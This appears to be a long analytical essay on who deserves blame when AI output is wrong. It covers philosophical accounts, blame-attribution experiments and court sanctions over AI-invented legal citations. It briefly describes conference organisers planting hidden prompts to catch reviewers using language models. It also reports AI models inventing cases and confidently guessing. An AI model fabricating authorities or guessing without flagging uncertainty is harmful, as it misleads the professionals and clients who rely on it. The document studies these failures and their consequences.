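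Kiener argues that a good practice of giving explanations might leave no need for blame unless it revealed that someone was at fault. That may be true for the lorry driver, but a client who has lost €6 million will probably want more than a sincere explanation. An explanation doesn't replace the money, and Kiener says little about repairing the harm.

### The moral crumple zone

When too many people are involved to hold them all responsible, the nearest one may get the blame. Madeleine Elish named this risk the moral crumple zone in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person close to an automated system may take the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

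The analyst is an obvious candidate because he is junior, he typed the question, and his name is on the draft. The manager could also be responsible, having agreed to answer for the report by signing it. But a manager who is given 40 reports to sign in an afternoon doesn't have enough time to find the errors. Whether the signature is a fair way to assign responsibility or makes the manager a crumple zone can therefore depend on how much time the firm allows for review.

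A user who had time to check the answer and knew how to, but didn't bother, is not a scapegoat, so the term doesn't excuse them.

### Four versions of the analyst's mistake

Who deserves blame depends on what people could do and know, so the answer can change even if the wrong figure and the €6 million loss stay the same.

**The analyst skipped an easy check.** He had a free afternoon but never called the supplier, so most of the blame is his. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile used the checker's own loss because that helps predict what he will do. To judge whether he was careless, we should count the whole loss, including the client's. He may have skipped the check because he would bear only a small part of that loss, but this doesn't excuse him.

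The manager also deserves blame for signing the report without asking where its main figure came from, but this doesn't reduce the analyst's share. The developer has a better defence here than in any other version, because it had warned users to check important facts and the analyst could easily have done so.

**The workload made checking every estimate impossible.** Suppose the report forecasts sales in 60 countries, all about equally important, and the analyst receives the assignment at noon, due at five. Each estimate takes 15 minutes to check, so checking them all would take 15 hours. He has time to check only 20, and the dishwasher market is among the other 40.

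The analyst had no control over whether he could check that figure, so most of the blame shifts to whoever set the deadline. That is the manager if the manager chose it, or the firm's leadership if it cut review time when it bought the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar but more dramatic case, in which soldiers know their legal duties but use an AI weapon unlawfully because they lack training or have not learned to resist pressure from their superiors.

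He still controlled what he told other people. If he let the manager believe that he had checked all 60 estimates, he deserves blame for that, though less if he had good reason to fear dismissal. If he wrote "40 of these are unchecked" at the top and the manager deleted it, he deserves almost no blame.

**Only an expert could have seen the error.** Suppose the model allows for the ten-year lifetime but doesn't mention that most restaurants in this country lease their dishwashers from detergent companies. Those companies build their own machines, so a foreign manufacturer can sell to hardly any restaurants. People in the local trade know this, but the client and the analyst don't. The analyst checks the number of kitchens, the price and the lifetime, and finds nothing wrong.

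The analyst lacked the knowledge to find this error, and nothing in the answer suggested he should look for it. If he made clear that he was a generalist, he deserves little blame. The firm deserves more if it sold advice about a trade that nobody on the team understood. Language models make this easier, because a generalist can now write a report that sounds like a specialist's.

Some of the blame may also move to the developer. Suppose its tests showed that the model was usually wrong about how equipment is sold in foreign markets, and it advertised the model to consultants without mentioning this, so they could not have known. Even Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly describing their dangers in the manual. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough, because it doesn't tell users which answers an expert should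 check.

**A careful check missed the error.** The analyst calls a supplier and asks how often restaurants get a new machine. The supplier mishears the question as one about servicing and says "every year". The analyst writes this down and keeps the €400 million figure. In this case, the manager also asked how the analyst had checked the figure, the firm gave him enough time, and the developer had tested the model and described its weaknesses honestly.

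Nobody here seems to deserve blame, since even a good check misses some errors. This is a responsibility gap in Königs's sense only if the model's autonomy is the reason nobody is to blame. There is some reason to think it is. If a colleague had made the original estimate, the client might have blamed the colleague for forgetting that dishwashers last ten years. But a model made the estimate instead, and the client can't blame the model.

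Johannes Himmelreich proposes that a responsibility gap exists if a person who did what the AI did would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on which person we imagine. A lazy colleague would deserve blame, but one who made an honest mistake might not. So there may be a gap in blame here, but it is probably small.

The analyst is now in much the same position as the lorry driver. He owes the client an explanation, and "I asked a supplier, but we misunderstood each other" would do. The firm took a fee for the estimate, so it probably also owes some repair, such as returning the fee or redoing the work for free. It is less clear whether the firm should bear the whole €6 million. Another possibility, which Matthias mentions, is to spread the cost through insurance or taxes, as society often does when nobody is at fault for an accident.

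### When nobody owns the judgement

In all four versions, we can trace the wrong number to the model, but often we can't trace an error this way. Over three weeks of conversation, a model might suggest that the client look at restaurants instead of hospitals, propose the criteria for comparing countries, and raise the objections that the report answers. Even if the analyst writes every word himself, he may not know which ideas were his.

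In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) calls this blending "contribution dissolution". The danger, in Ye's view, is an "unowned judgment", which AI has shaped and no person or institution is ready to stand behind. Asking whether someone used AI doesn't reveal whether a judgment is unowned, because a reviewer of scientific papers can still defend his own criticisms after a model polishes them, but can't defend a model's criticisms that he is unable to evaluate.

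Ye's example is ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference that banned language models from one of its reviewing tracks. The organisers used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the rule, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break it. But detecting that a model was used doesn't show which parts of a review it contributed or whether the reviewer agreed with them. Ye proposes that institutions choose certain judgements, such as whether a paper is original, and require a named person to understand, endorse and, if necessary, correct each one. A consulting firm could do the same for the main figure in a report.

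Camargo's *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that blending human and AI work makes responsibility disappear. In his example, a model inserts a division by zero into a university's enrolment software, a developer approves the change without reading it closely, and a student can't enrol. Even if the person and the model created the software together, we can still say who introduced the fault, who should have caught it, and who has to get the student enrolled, though the answer may not be the same each time.

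The objection is harder to apply to three weeks of conversation, where there is no single faulty line to trace. But its main point still holds, because duties don't depend on who had an idea first. The reviewer agreed to judge the paper, so if he submits a criticism he can't defend, he has failed in that duty and deserves blame. When nobody owns a judgement, someone responsible for it has usually failed to take ownership. Ye would probably accept much of this, having argued that records of who contributed what cannot settle who must answer for the result.

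People also seem able to accept responsibility for work that doesn't feel like theirs. Camargo describes a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, in which participants felt less ownership of code as AI contributed more of it, but their willingness to be accountable for the finished software stayed fairly stable. However, participants faced no consequences for saying they would be accountable, and people may feel differently after the software has failed.

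### Full blame but less credit

If the analyst had copied a correct figure of €40 million without checking it, we would hardly praise him, but we would blame him for copying €400 million in the same way. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI creates a similar asymmetry. In Klenk's (2025) summary of the argument in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, people who write with AI's help risk blame if things go wrong but don't earn corresponding praise if things go well.

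Someone who copies an AI's answer may deserve blame if it is wrong but little credit if it is right, because credit and blame seem to have different requirements. Credit usually rewards skill or effort, and copying takes little of either. Blame for carelessness requires only that someone failed to do what they should have done, and copying an answer without checking it can be such a failure.

One objection is that people often earn credit by directing work that others carry out. Camargo mentions art directors, who can shape a work without making every mark. Klenk cites Hurshman and colleagues' comparison of language model users to senior authors on scientific papers, who may direct the research without writing the text. An analyst who noticed that the model had left out the lifetime of a dishwasher would deserve more credit than one who multiplied correctly by himself.

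This suggests that the asymmetry applies to unchecked copying, not to using AI in general. The analyst who phoned the supplier and misunderstood the answer deserves little or no blame, and if the call had exposed the error, he would have deserved real credit. In both cases, his responsibility depends on how well he directed and checked the work.

Employers who give people less credit whenever they mention using AI may also make errors harder to trace. Ye describes a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists used AI widely but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or less professional. An editor who doesn't know that a model drafted a paragraph has less reason to check it for the mistakes that models make.

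### Can the model deserve blame?

According to *Instrumental Robots* (2020), most philosophers who write about the subject think present AI systems can't be morally responsible because they are not moral agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), Coeckelbergh allows that some AI systems may act or decide. But he assumes they lack the capacities for moral agency, so responsibility stays with the people who develop and use them.

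A model would have to change in different ways to bear each kind of responsibility. To deserve blame in the full sense, it would have to understand why misleading a client matters and be able to act on that understanding. To deserve punishment, it would presumably need something to lose. To repair the harm, it would need money or some other way to make up the loss. To give an explanation like the one the lorry driver owes, it would have to report its real reasons and mean its apology. The model that Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned apologised readily but did not change its conclusion.

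Christian List argues that AI systems might be responsible in the way organisations are. We blame companies for what they do, though they aren't people either. But a company has money and can change its policies. Coeckelbergh adds that a company's responsibility still traces back to human beings.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend a more limited claim. They imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He runs over a man lying in a dark, narrow street because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. They then imagine a self-driving taxi, Tesber, that has the same goal and does the same thing for the same reason. They argue that if Travis deserves blame because he is indifferent to right and wrong, Tesber does too.

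Altehenger and colleagues mean by this that it is fitting to judge the taxi negatively and disapprove of what it did. They rely on a theory that explains indifference as the absence of certain desires, such as a desire to do what is right. A critic can reply that lacking such a desire shows indifference only in something capable of caring, since otherwise a falling rock would be indifferent too. Altehenger and colleagues therefore need Tesber to be more like Travis than like the rock, and they can argue that it is because it can pursue a goal and weigh what it detects. The main dispute is whether these abilities are enough.

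Even if Altehenger and colleagues are right about the taxi, the model in the dishwasher case is harder to blame. Tesber detected the man and drove on, whereas the model left out a step in a calculation, which looks more like an honest mistake than indifference to the client. A model trained to guess when it doesn't know is arguably indifferent to the truth, but the developer chose that training. Altehenger and colleagues also accept that something can deserve blame in their sense without deserving punishment or owing anyone an explanation. The client could disapprove of the model but would still have to ask the firm or the developer what went wrong.

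## Whom people blame when a person and an AI err together

The client in the dishwasher case, the analyst's employer, and a jury, if the case reaches one, will each decide whom to blame without relying on philosophical theory. In some experiments, people held a worker more responsible for an error because the worker's partner was an AI. In others, the AI's involvement reduced the blame placed on the person.

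### An error by a bank's lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants imagined a bank employee who assessed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. In some versions, they imagined themselves as the employee. They then learned that the team had made an error, but not which member had caused it. They used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee).

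| Study | People | Employee | Error | With a colleague | With an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| 2 | 602 in all | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 | +13.2 |
| 2 | | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant | Loans too large to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
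| 4 | 601 in all | Someone else | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |
| 4 | | Participant | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |

One of the paper's tables gives 65.6 instead of 64.6 for the falsified information. That would make the largest difference 14 points, but the paper's other statistics are consistent with 13.

The researchers call this effect AI-induced human responsibility. It was about as large for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified records. It also appeared when people judged themselves, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. In the fourth study, participants still gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave an employee called Jo, whether the teammate was an AI or a human. In the first study, participants put slightly more than half the responsibility on the AI, but they put even more on a human colleague.

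The averages may hide a disagreement, since people's answers in the second study varied much more when the teammate was an AI. An average of 65 could arise if 70% of people split the responsibility evenly and 30% put all of it on the employee, perhaps because they think a machine can't be responsible for anything (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 65). That split would also produce about as much variation as the researchers observed. Other patterns could fit, but if this one is right, most people treated the AI as they would have treated a colleague.

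Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. An AI works within limits that people set, so the employee looks like the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. On a similar slider for autonomy, participants in the second study gave the employee about 71 points with an AI teammate and 53 with a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for less than half of the increase in responsibility assigned to the employee when the teammate was an AI (5.3 of 12.2 points). Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so those who had just blamed the employee may have rated the employee as more autonomous to be consistent.

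The researchers also tested two other explanations and found support for neither. The first was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of worth, so they take ownership of mistakes to compensate. But participants with an AI teammate did not feel measurably more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse the AI because it seems to have less of a mind. Participants did rate its mind lower than a colleague's (3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 to 5.0), but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

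All four studies concerned imagined errors at a bank, so nobody's job was at risk. An employee who stood to lose a bonus might blame the AI more readily. The sliders also left out the manager, the bank and the AI's developer, so any responsibility that people took off the AI had to go to the employee. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which would have meant publishing their predictions and planned analyses beforehand.

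### When the AI becomes an excuse

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) asked people about drivers who used a warning system. People held the system partly responsible if it ran on AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, although they saw both as mere tools. According to PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools*, they held the driver less responsible for a crash if an AI assistant had been active. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blame an AI more if they see a human-like mind in it. In the bank studies, however, perceived mind made no measurable difference.

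People seem readier to excuse themselves than others when an AI was also involved. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies, with 1,259 people, of harm that involved both a person and an AI. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger and kept $8. Before the choice, an AI adviser had described this split as either ethical or unethical. Participants rated the choice from −50 (very bad, or deserving a lot of blame) to +50.

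| | AI called it ethical | AI called it unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Judging themselves | −11.6 | −18.2 |
| Judging Riley | −20.8 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged Riley when the AI had approved, and more harshly when it had not. Oddly, they thought worse of Riley for following the AI's approval than for ignoring its disapproval. The study had no human adviser, so a friend's approval might have been just as good an excuse.

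*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) compared AI and human advisers in a preregistered experiment with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. A separate group of 633 evaluators could then each spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

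On average, evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing someone who had received no advice and kept everything. They spent 4.35 points if a person had recommended the selfish choice and 4.33 if an AI had. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or an AI. Evaluators punished people most for ignoring advice to be generous, which is the opposite of how participants judged Riley.

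The evaluators also divided 100 points of responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, they gave a human adviser 37.8 points and an AI adviser 35.7. As in the bank studies, they therefore held the person who followed the AI slightly more responsible, but only by about 2 points. Leib and colleagues suggest that the evaluators may not have wanted to pay for such a small difference. The evaluators could also punish only the decision-maker, which may have drawn their attention away from the adviser.

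The advisers in these two experiments recommended or excused selfishness, but they didn't mislead anyone about the facts. The analyst believed the market was worth €400 million, so people might judge him more kindly than someone who knowingly kept money from a charity.

### Overseers with little or no choice

*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people felt less responsible for the outcome of a task when they worked beside a virtual agent that could also act. However, their brain activity suggested that they were tracking their own actions more closely.

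Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people assign responsibility differently depending on how much choice an AI leaves them. In a preregistered experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out some, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were for the crash.

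People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no measurable difference.

But the people with two or more actions could not have prevented the crash either. They seem to have felt responsible because they had made a choice. A company could therefore give its staff useless options and make them feel responsible for failures they can't prevent, which is one way to create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

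In the first nine situations, the AI always left the right action available. Only people with a single option made measurably better decisions, so the most accurate group also felt least responsible for the later crash. A person who can only approve the AI's choice adds nothing but delay if the AI is always right, and lacks a needed alternative if it is sometimes wrong.

The abstract of Faas and colleagues' paper says that the number of options did not affect how responsible people thought the AI was, but the results show a difference between the groups with one option and six options. Participants rated the AI and its developer as equally responsible, and Faas and colleagues infer that people treated the AI as a moral agent. That may go too far, because someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may only mean that it caused the crash, the way a loose floorboard can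 cause someone to spill soup.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they compared the AI with different things. Suppose people give an employee 100% of the responsibility for an error made alone, 65% if the employee worked with an AI, and 52% if they worked with a colleague. Adding an AI then reduces the employee's share by 35 percentage points, while replacing a colleague with an AI raises it by 13. Both results can be true because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a colleague, while Longin and colleagues compared an AI with a mechanical device, which takes no share of the responsibility.

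What the AI does also affects whom people blame. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 people read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI separately, on scales from 1 to 7.

| The AI's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
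|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The AI's rating rose by 2.77 points from the first row to the last, but the reviewer's fell by only 1.69. People rated the two separately, so they didn't have to take responsibility from one to give it to the other, as the bank's sliders had required. The descriptions changed both the AI's role and the reviewer's power to correct the recommendation, so the ratings don't show which change mattered more. The middle row is closest to the dishwasher case, because the analyst could have checked the figure and rejected it. In that row, people held the reviewer more responsible than the AI.

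Whether people are judging themselves or others explains less of the conflict. In the fourth bank study, an AI teammate raised people's own share of the responsibility by about as much as it raised Jo's. Self-interest lowered the share people took but did not remove the AI's effect. The participants who kept $8 had a better excuse because the AI had approved that exact choice, whereas nobody in the bank studies knew what the AI had done.

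When it is clear who decided to do harm, people mostly blame that person. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested a scenario in which an AI told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack banks. On average, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 out of 100 and the AI's at 25. The analyst's case is less clear because the model produced the error and he failed to check it. A client who knows only that "the team used AI" is in much the same position as the participants in the bank studies, and may blame the analyst before finding out what happened.

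### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Doctors have more reason to worry about such judgements, because a jury may decide whether they are liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. These are the results for the bleed:

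| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case involved no AI | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often it makes such errors | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. Bernstein calls the increase to nearly 75% an "AI penalty". Part of this penalty is reasonable, because if the AI found the bleed, it was probably visible, and the radiologist had received a warning to look again. How much the warning should count depends on how often the AI gives false alarms. If nine out of ten of its flags are wrong, dismissing one is an ordinary part of the job, but jurors who know only about this case see only that the doctor dismissed a correct flag.

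The risk of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and she is right about 990 of them. If she trusts her own judgement, she misses ten abnormalities, each with a record showing that the AI found it. If she acts on every flag, she catches all ten, but 990 patients have tests they don't need. Those extra tests may be worthwhile when the AI is looking for brain bleeds, but fear of being sued pushes her to order them for less dangerous conditions too, where they may not be.

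The pressure to agree with the AI applies mainly when it flags a problem. If the AI calls a scan clear and the radiologist sees a bleed, she can report it, leaving no missed bleed to sue over. An earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults looked at treatment instead of diagnosis. It suggested that doctors who follow an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

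AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors the AI's error rates made them less severe towards radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right until they learn otherwise.

That explanation works less well when the AI also missed the bleed, because those jurors already knew the AI had made a mistake. They learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it marks as clear that contain an abnormality. If this rate was low, jurors may have concluded that a bleed both the AI and the radiologist missed must have been unusually hard to see.

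*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same research team, tested whether the radiologist's working method affects blame. Its 282 participants considered a case where the AI had flagged the bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% found the radiologist at fault, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result.

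The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so jurors may have seen the extra reading itself as evidence of care. A hospital could adopt the method for legal protection even if it caught no more bleeds, though Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a medical publication, that reading every scan twice takes longer. It is unclear whether a second reading would protect a radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed.

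Real jurors would hear from lawyers and expert witnesses, and a judge would explain the malpractice rules to them. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that public views of AI are changing quickly, so jurors who have often seen it make mistakes may be more forgiving of a doctor who overrules it.

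## How courts and professions discipline AI errors

Jurors may forgive a radiologist who seems to have worked carefully with an AI. A judge who finds an invented case in a lawyer's brief has less to consider, because the lawyer vouched for the whole document by signing it. False citations are the best documented AI errors in professional work, since anyone can look up a case and courts publish many of their rulings on false citations.

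### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*). On 23 November 2026, it listed 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

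*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, normally includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Most entries concern fake citations, and others involve false quotations or real cases that don't support the argument.

This count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, errors that a judge noticed but didn't write about, and most unpublished rulings. It also covers some countries better than others. Charlotin says US court information is easier to obtain, and 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 came from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software company. A British tracker had reached 100 cases by late October, including suspected errors as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

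The count isn't a rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 bad ones would be about 1 in 430 if there have been a million, or 1 in 43 if there have been 100,000. AI use is common. Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

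The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and largely credits better models and tools. But some of the fall may only reflect delays in finding cases. With the 117 recorded so far for the fourth quarter, the 2026 total is 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, and the last two weeks of that year are unlikely to have produced the other 254. Charlotin probably found many of them later, and may yet find more from summer 2026.

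Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Courts can do less to people who have no licence to lose, but they can still reject the argument, dismiss the claim or order the person to pay the other side's costs. In an early Australian case, the court dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited fictitious authorities, but imposed no further penalty.

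In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked at which lawyers get caught by analysing 114 US cases from Charlotin's database. The cases dated from June 2023 to October 2025 and involved 129 firms and government offices.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 9% |
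| Government | 2 | 2% |

The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

Pfefferkorn suggests that AI appeals strongly to lawyers in small practices because they have heavy caseloads and little support. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare the 90% figure with small practices' share of all court work. If they file most briefs, they would also file most of the bad ones even if they were no more error-prone than large firms. Large firms may also make the same mistakes but have junior lawyers who catch them before filing.

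### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document in a US federal court certifies that its arguments rest on existing law or on serious reasons to change it. The lawyer must have reached that view after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The test is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believed that a cited case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up.

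The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin, they were punished for standing by the cases as well as for citing them.

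The signature rule applies even when nobody can establish where an error came from. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied having used generative AI to write that section, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). Without deciding whether AI was used, the court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

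The lawyer is responsible for the brief because of a promise made at the end of the process, so the court doesn't need to reconstruct how the brief was written. This avoids the difficulty Ye described, in which a person and a model work together until nobody can say who contributed what. The promise also explains why a lawyer can't escape responsibility by blaming a colleague, although courts disagree about how hard to punish the colleagues.

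### Errors that passed through several hands

In Georgia, false citations produced by AI ended up in a judge's order. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft the state's briefs against the request and a proposed order for the trial judge, and did not verify the citations. The judge signed the order as drafted, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). Payne's lawyer told the state's Supreme Court that he hadn't noticed the false cases either.

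The Supreme Court of Georgia found that nine citations in the order were to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the point. At the hearing, the prosecutor said she didn't believe those citations had been in her version of the order. She later admitted that AI had produced them, identified twelve more bad citations in her briefs to the trial court, and withdrew nine authorities from her brief on appeal.

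Justice Land's opinion for the court in *Payne v. State* (2026) suspended the prosecutor from appearing before the Supreme Court for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal education. The court also admonished the district attorney's office, which had filed the briefs. Two justices dissented from the admonishment, arguing that the district attorney has to be able to trust her staff, and that she had already apologised, disciplined the prosecutor and promised new policies.

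The Supreme Court instructed the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side had drafted, but did not reprimand the judge. It encouraged trial judges generally to review proposed orders carefully, and left any further discipline of lawyers or judges to other bodies. Payne, who had no part in the error, has to wait for a new ruling on her request.

In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned all four lawyers in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute between a lawyer and the city over unpaid legal fees. The city's filings cited four nonexistent cases and the plaintiff's cited two. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a local lawyer whose signature also appeared on them. None of the lawyers knew about the false cases in their own filings until Judge Sharion Aycock tried to find them and couldn't.

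| Lawyer | What the lawyer did | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's drafter | Used an AI drafting program and said she didn't know AI could invent cases | $2,500 fine, two-year ban from the court, a course on AI |
| Plaintiff's local lawyer | Discussed the drafts but didn't check the citations | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
| City's drafter | Relied on an AI research tool without checking, against her own firm's policy | $3,500 fine, two-year ban from the court |
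| City's local lawyer | Let the drafter add his signature to filings he hadn't read | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

Judge Aycock held that the drafters bore more responsibility and had acted in bad faith, while the local lawyers had been careless. She also sent the order to the lawyers' state bars, which license and discipline them. The city's drafter pointed out that her legal arguments were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge quoted an earlier ruling that called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave her no credit for it.

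In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with a local lawyer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The city's local lawyer in Mississippi had also taken responsibility, and nobody had shown him the filings. But he had regularly let the drafter sign for him, which may be worse than having too little time on one occasion.

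A separate case in Delaware's Court of Chancery concerned a law firm's responsibility as well as its lawyer's. A lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger had used AI to revise a brief, and the opposing lawyers found false quotations in it within five days. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and he blamed the original errors on a paralegal's review. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to verify by relying on a paralegal, let alone on an AI program. The court's rules make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, so she ordered both the lawyer and the firm to explain themselves.

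Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports the outcome. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and hadn't rechecked the citations himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It spared the firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees, because it considered these safeguards exceptional circumstances.

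In England, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited an invented precedent, *R v J*, three times in the written record of her decision to continue prosecuting a child. She made the decision on 21 April 2026, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed it six days later. The child's lawyers discovered the error after the CPS sent them the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009, but the lawyers objected that the principles she relied on weren't in that decision either.

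Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because they found nothing wrong with the legal principles. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that they did not indicate that they would take any action. The judgment doesn't mention AI. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, but the CPS confirmed only that it came from internet research.

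The English judges thus accepted the kind of argument that Judge Aycock rejected, but they were deciding whether the prosecution could go ahead, and a fake citation for a correct principle doesn't make the principle wrong. Judge Aycock's decision was about whether the lawyer had done her job. English courts can also punish lawyers for misusing AI. In June 2025 a senior judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, warned that the penalties ranged from public admonishment to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

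| Case | Who could have caught the error | Who found it | Whom the court sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | The prosecutor, her office, the defence lawyer, the trial judge | The Supreme Court | The prosecutor, and her office (admonished) |
| Mississippi | All four lawyers | The judge | All four lawyers |
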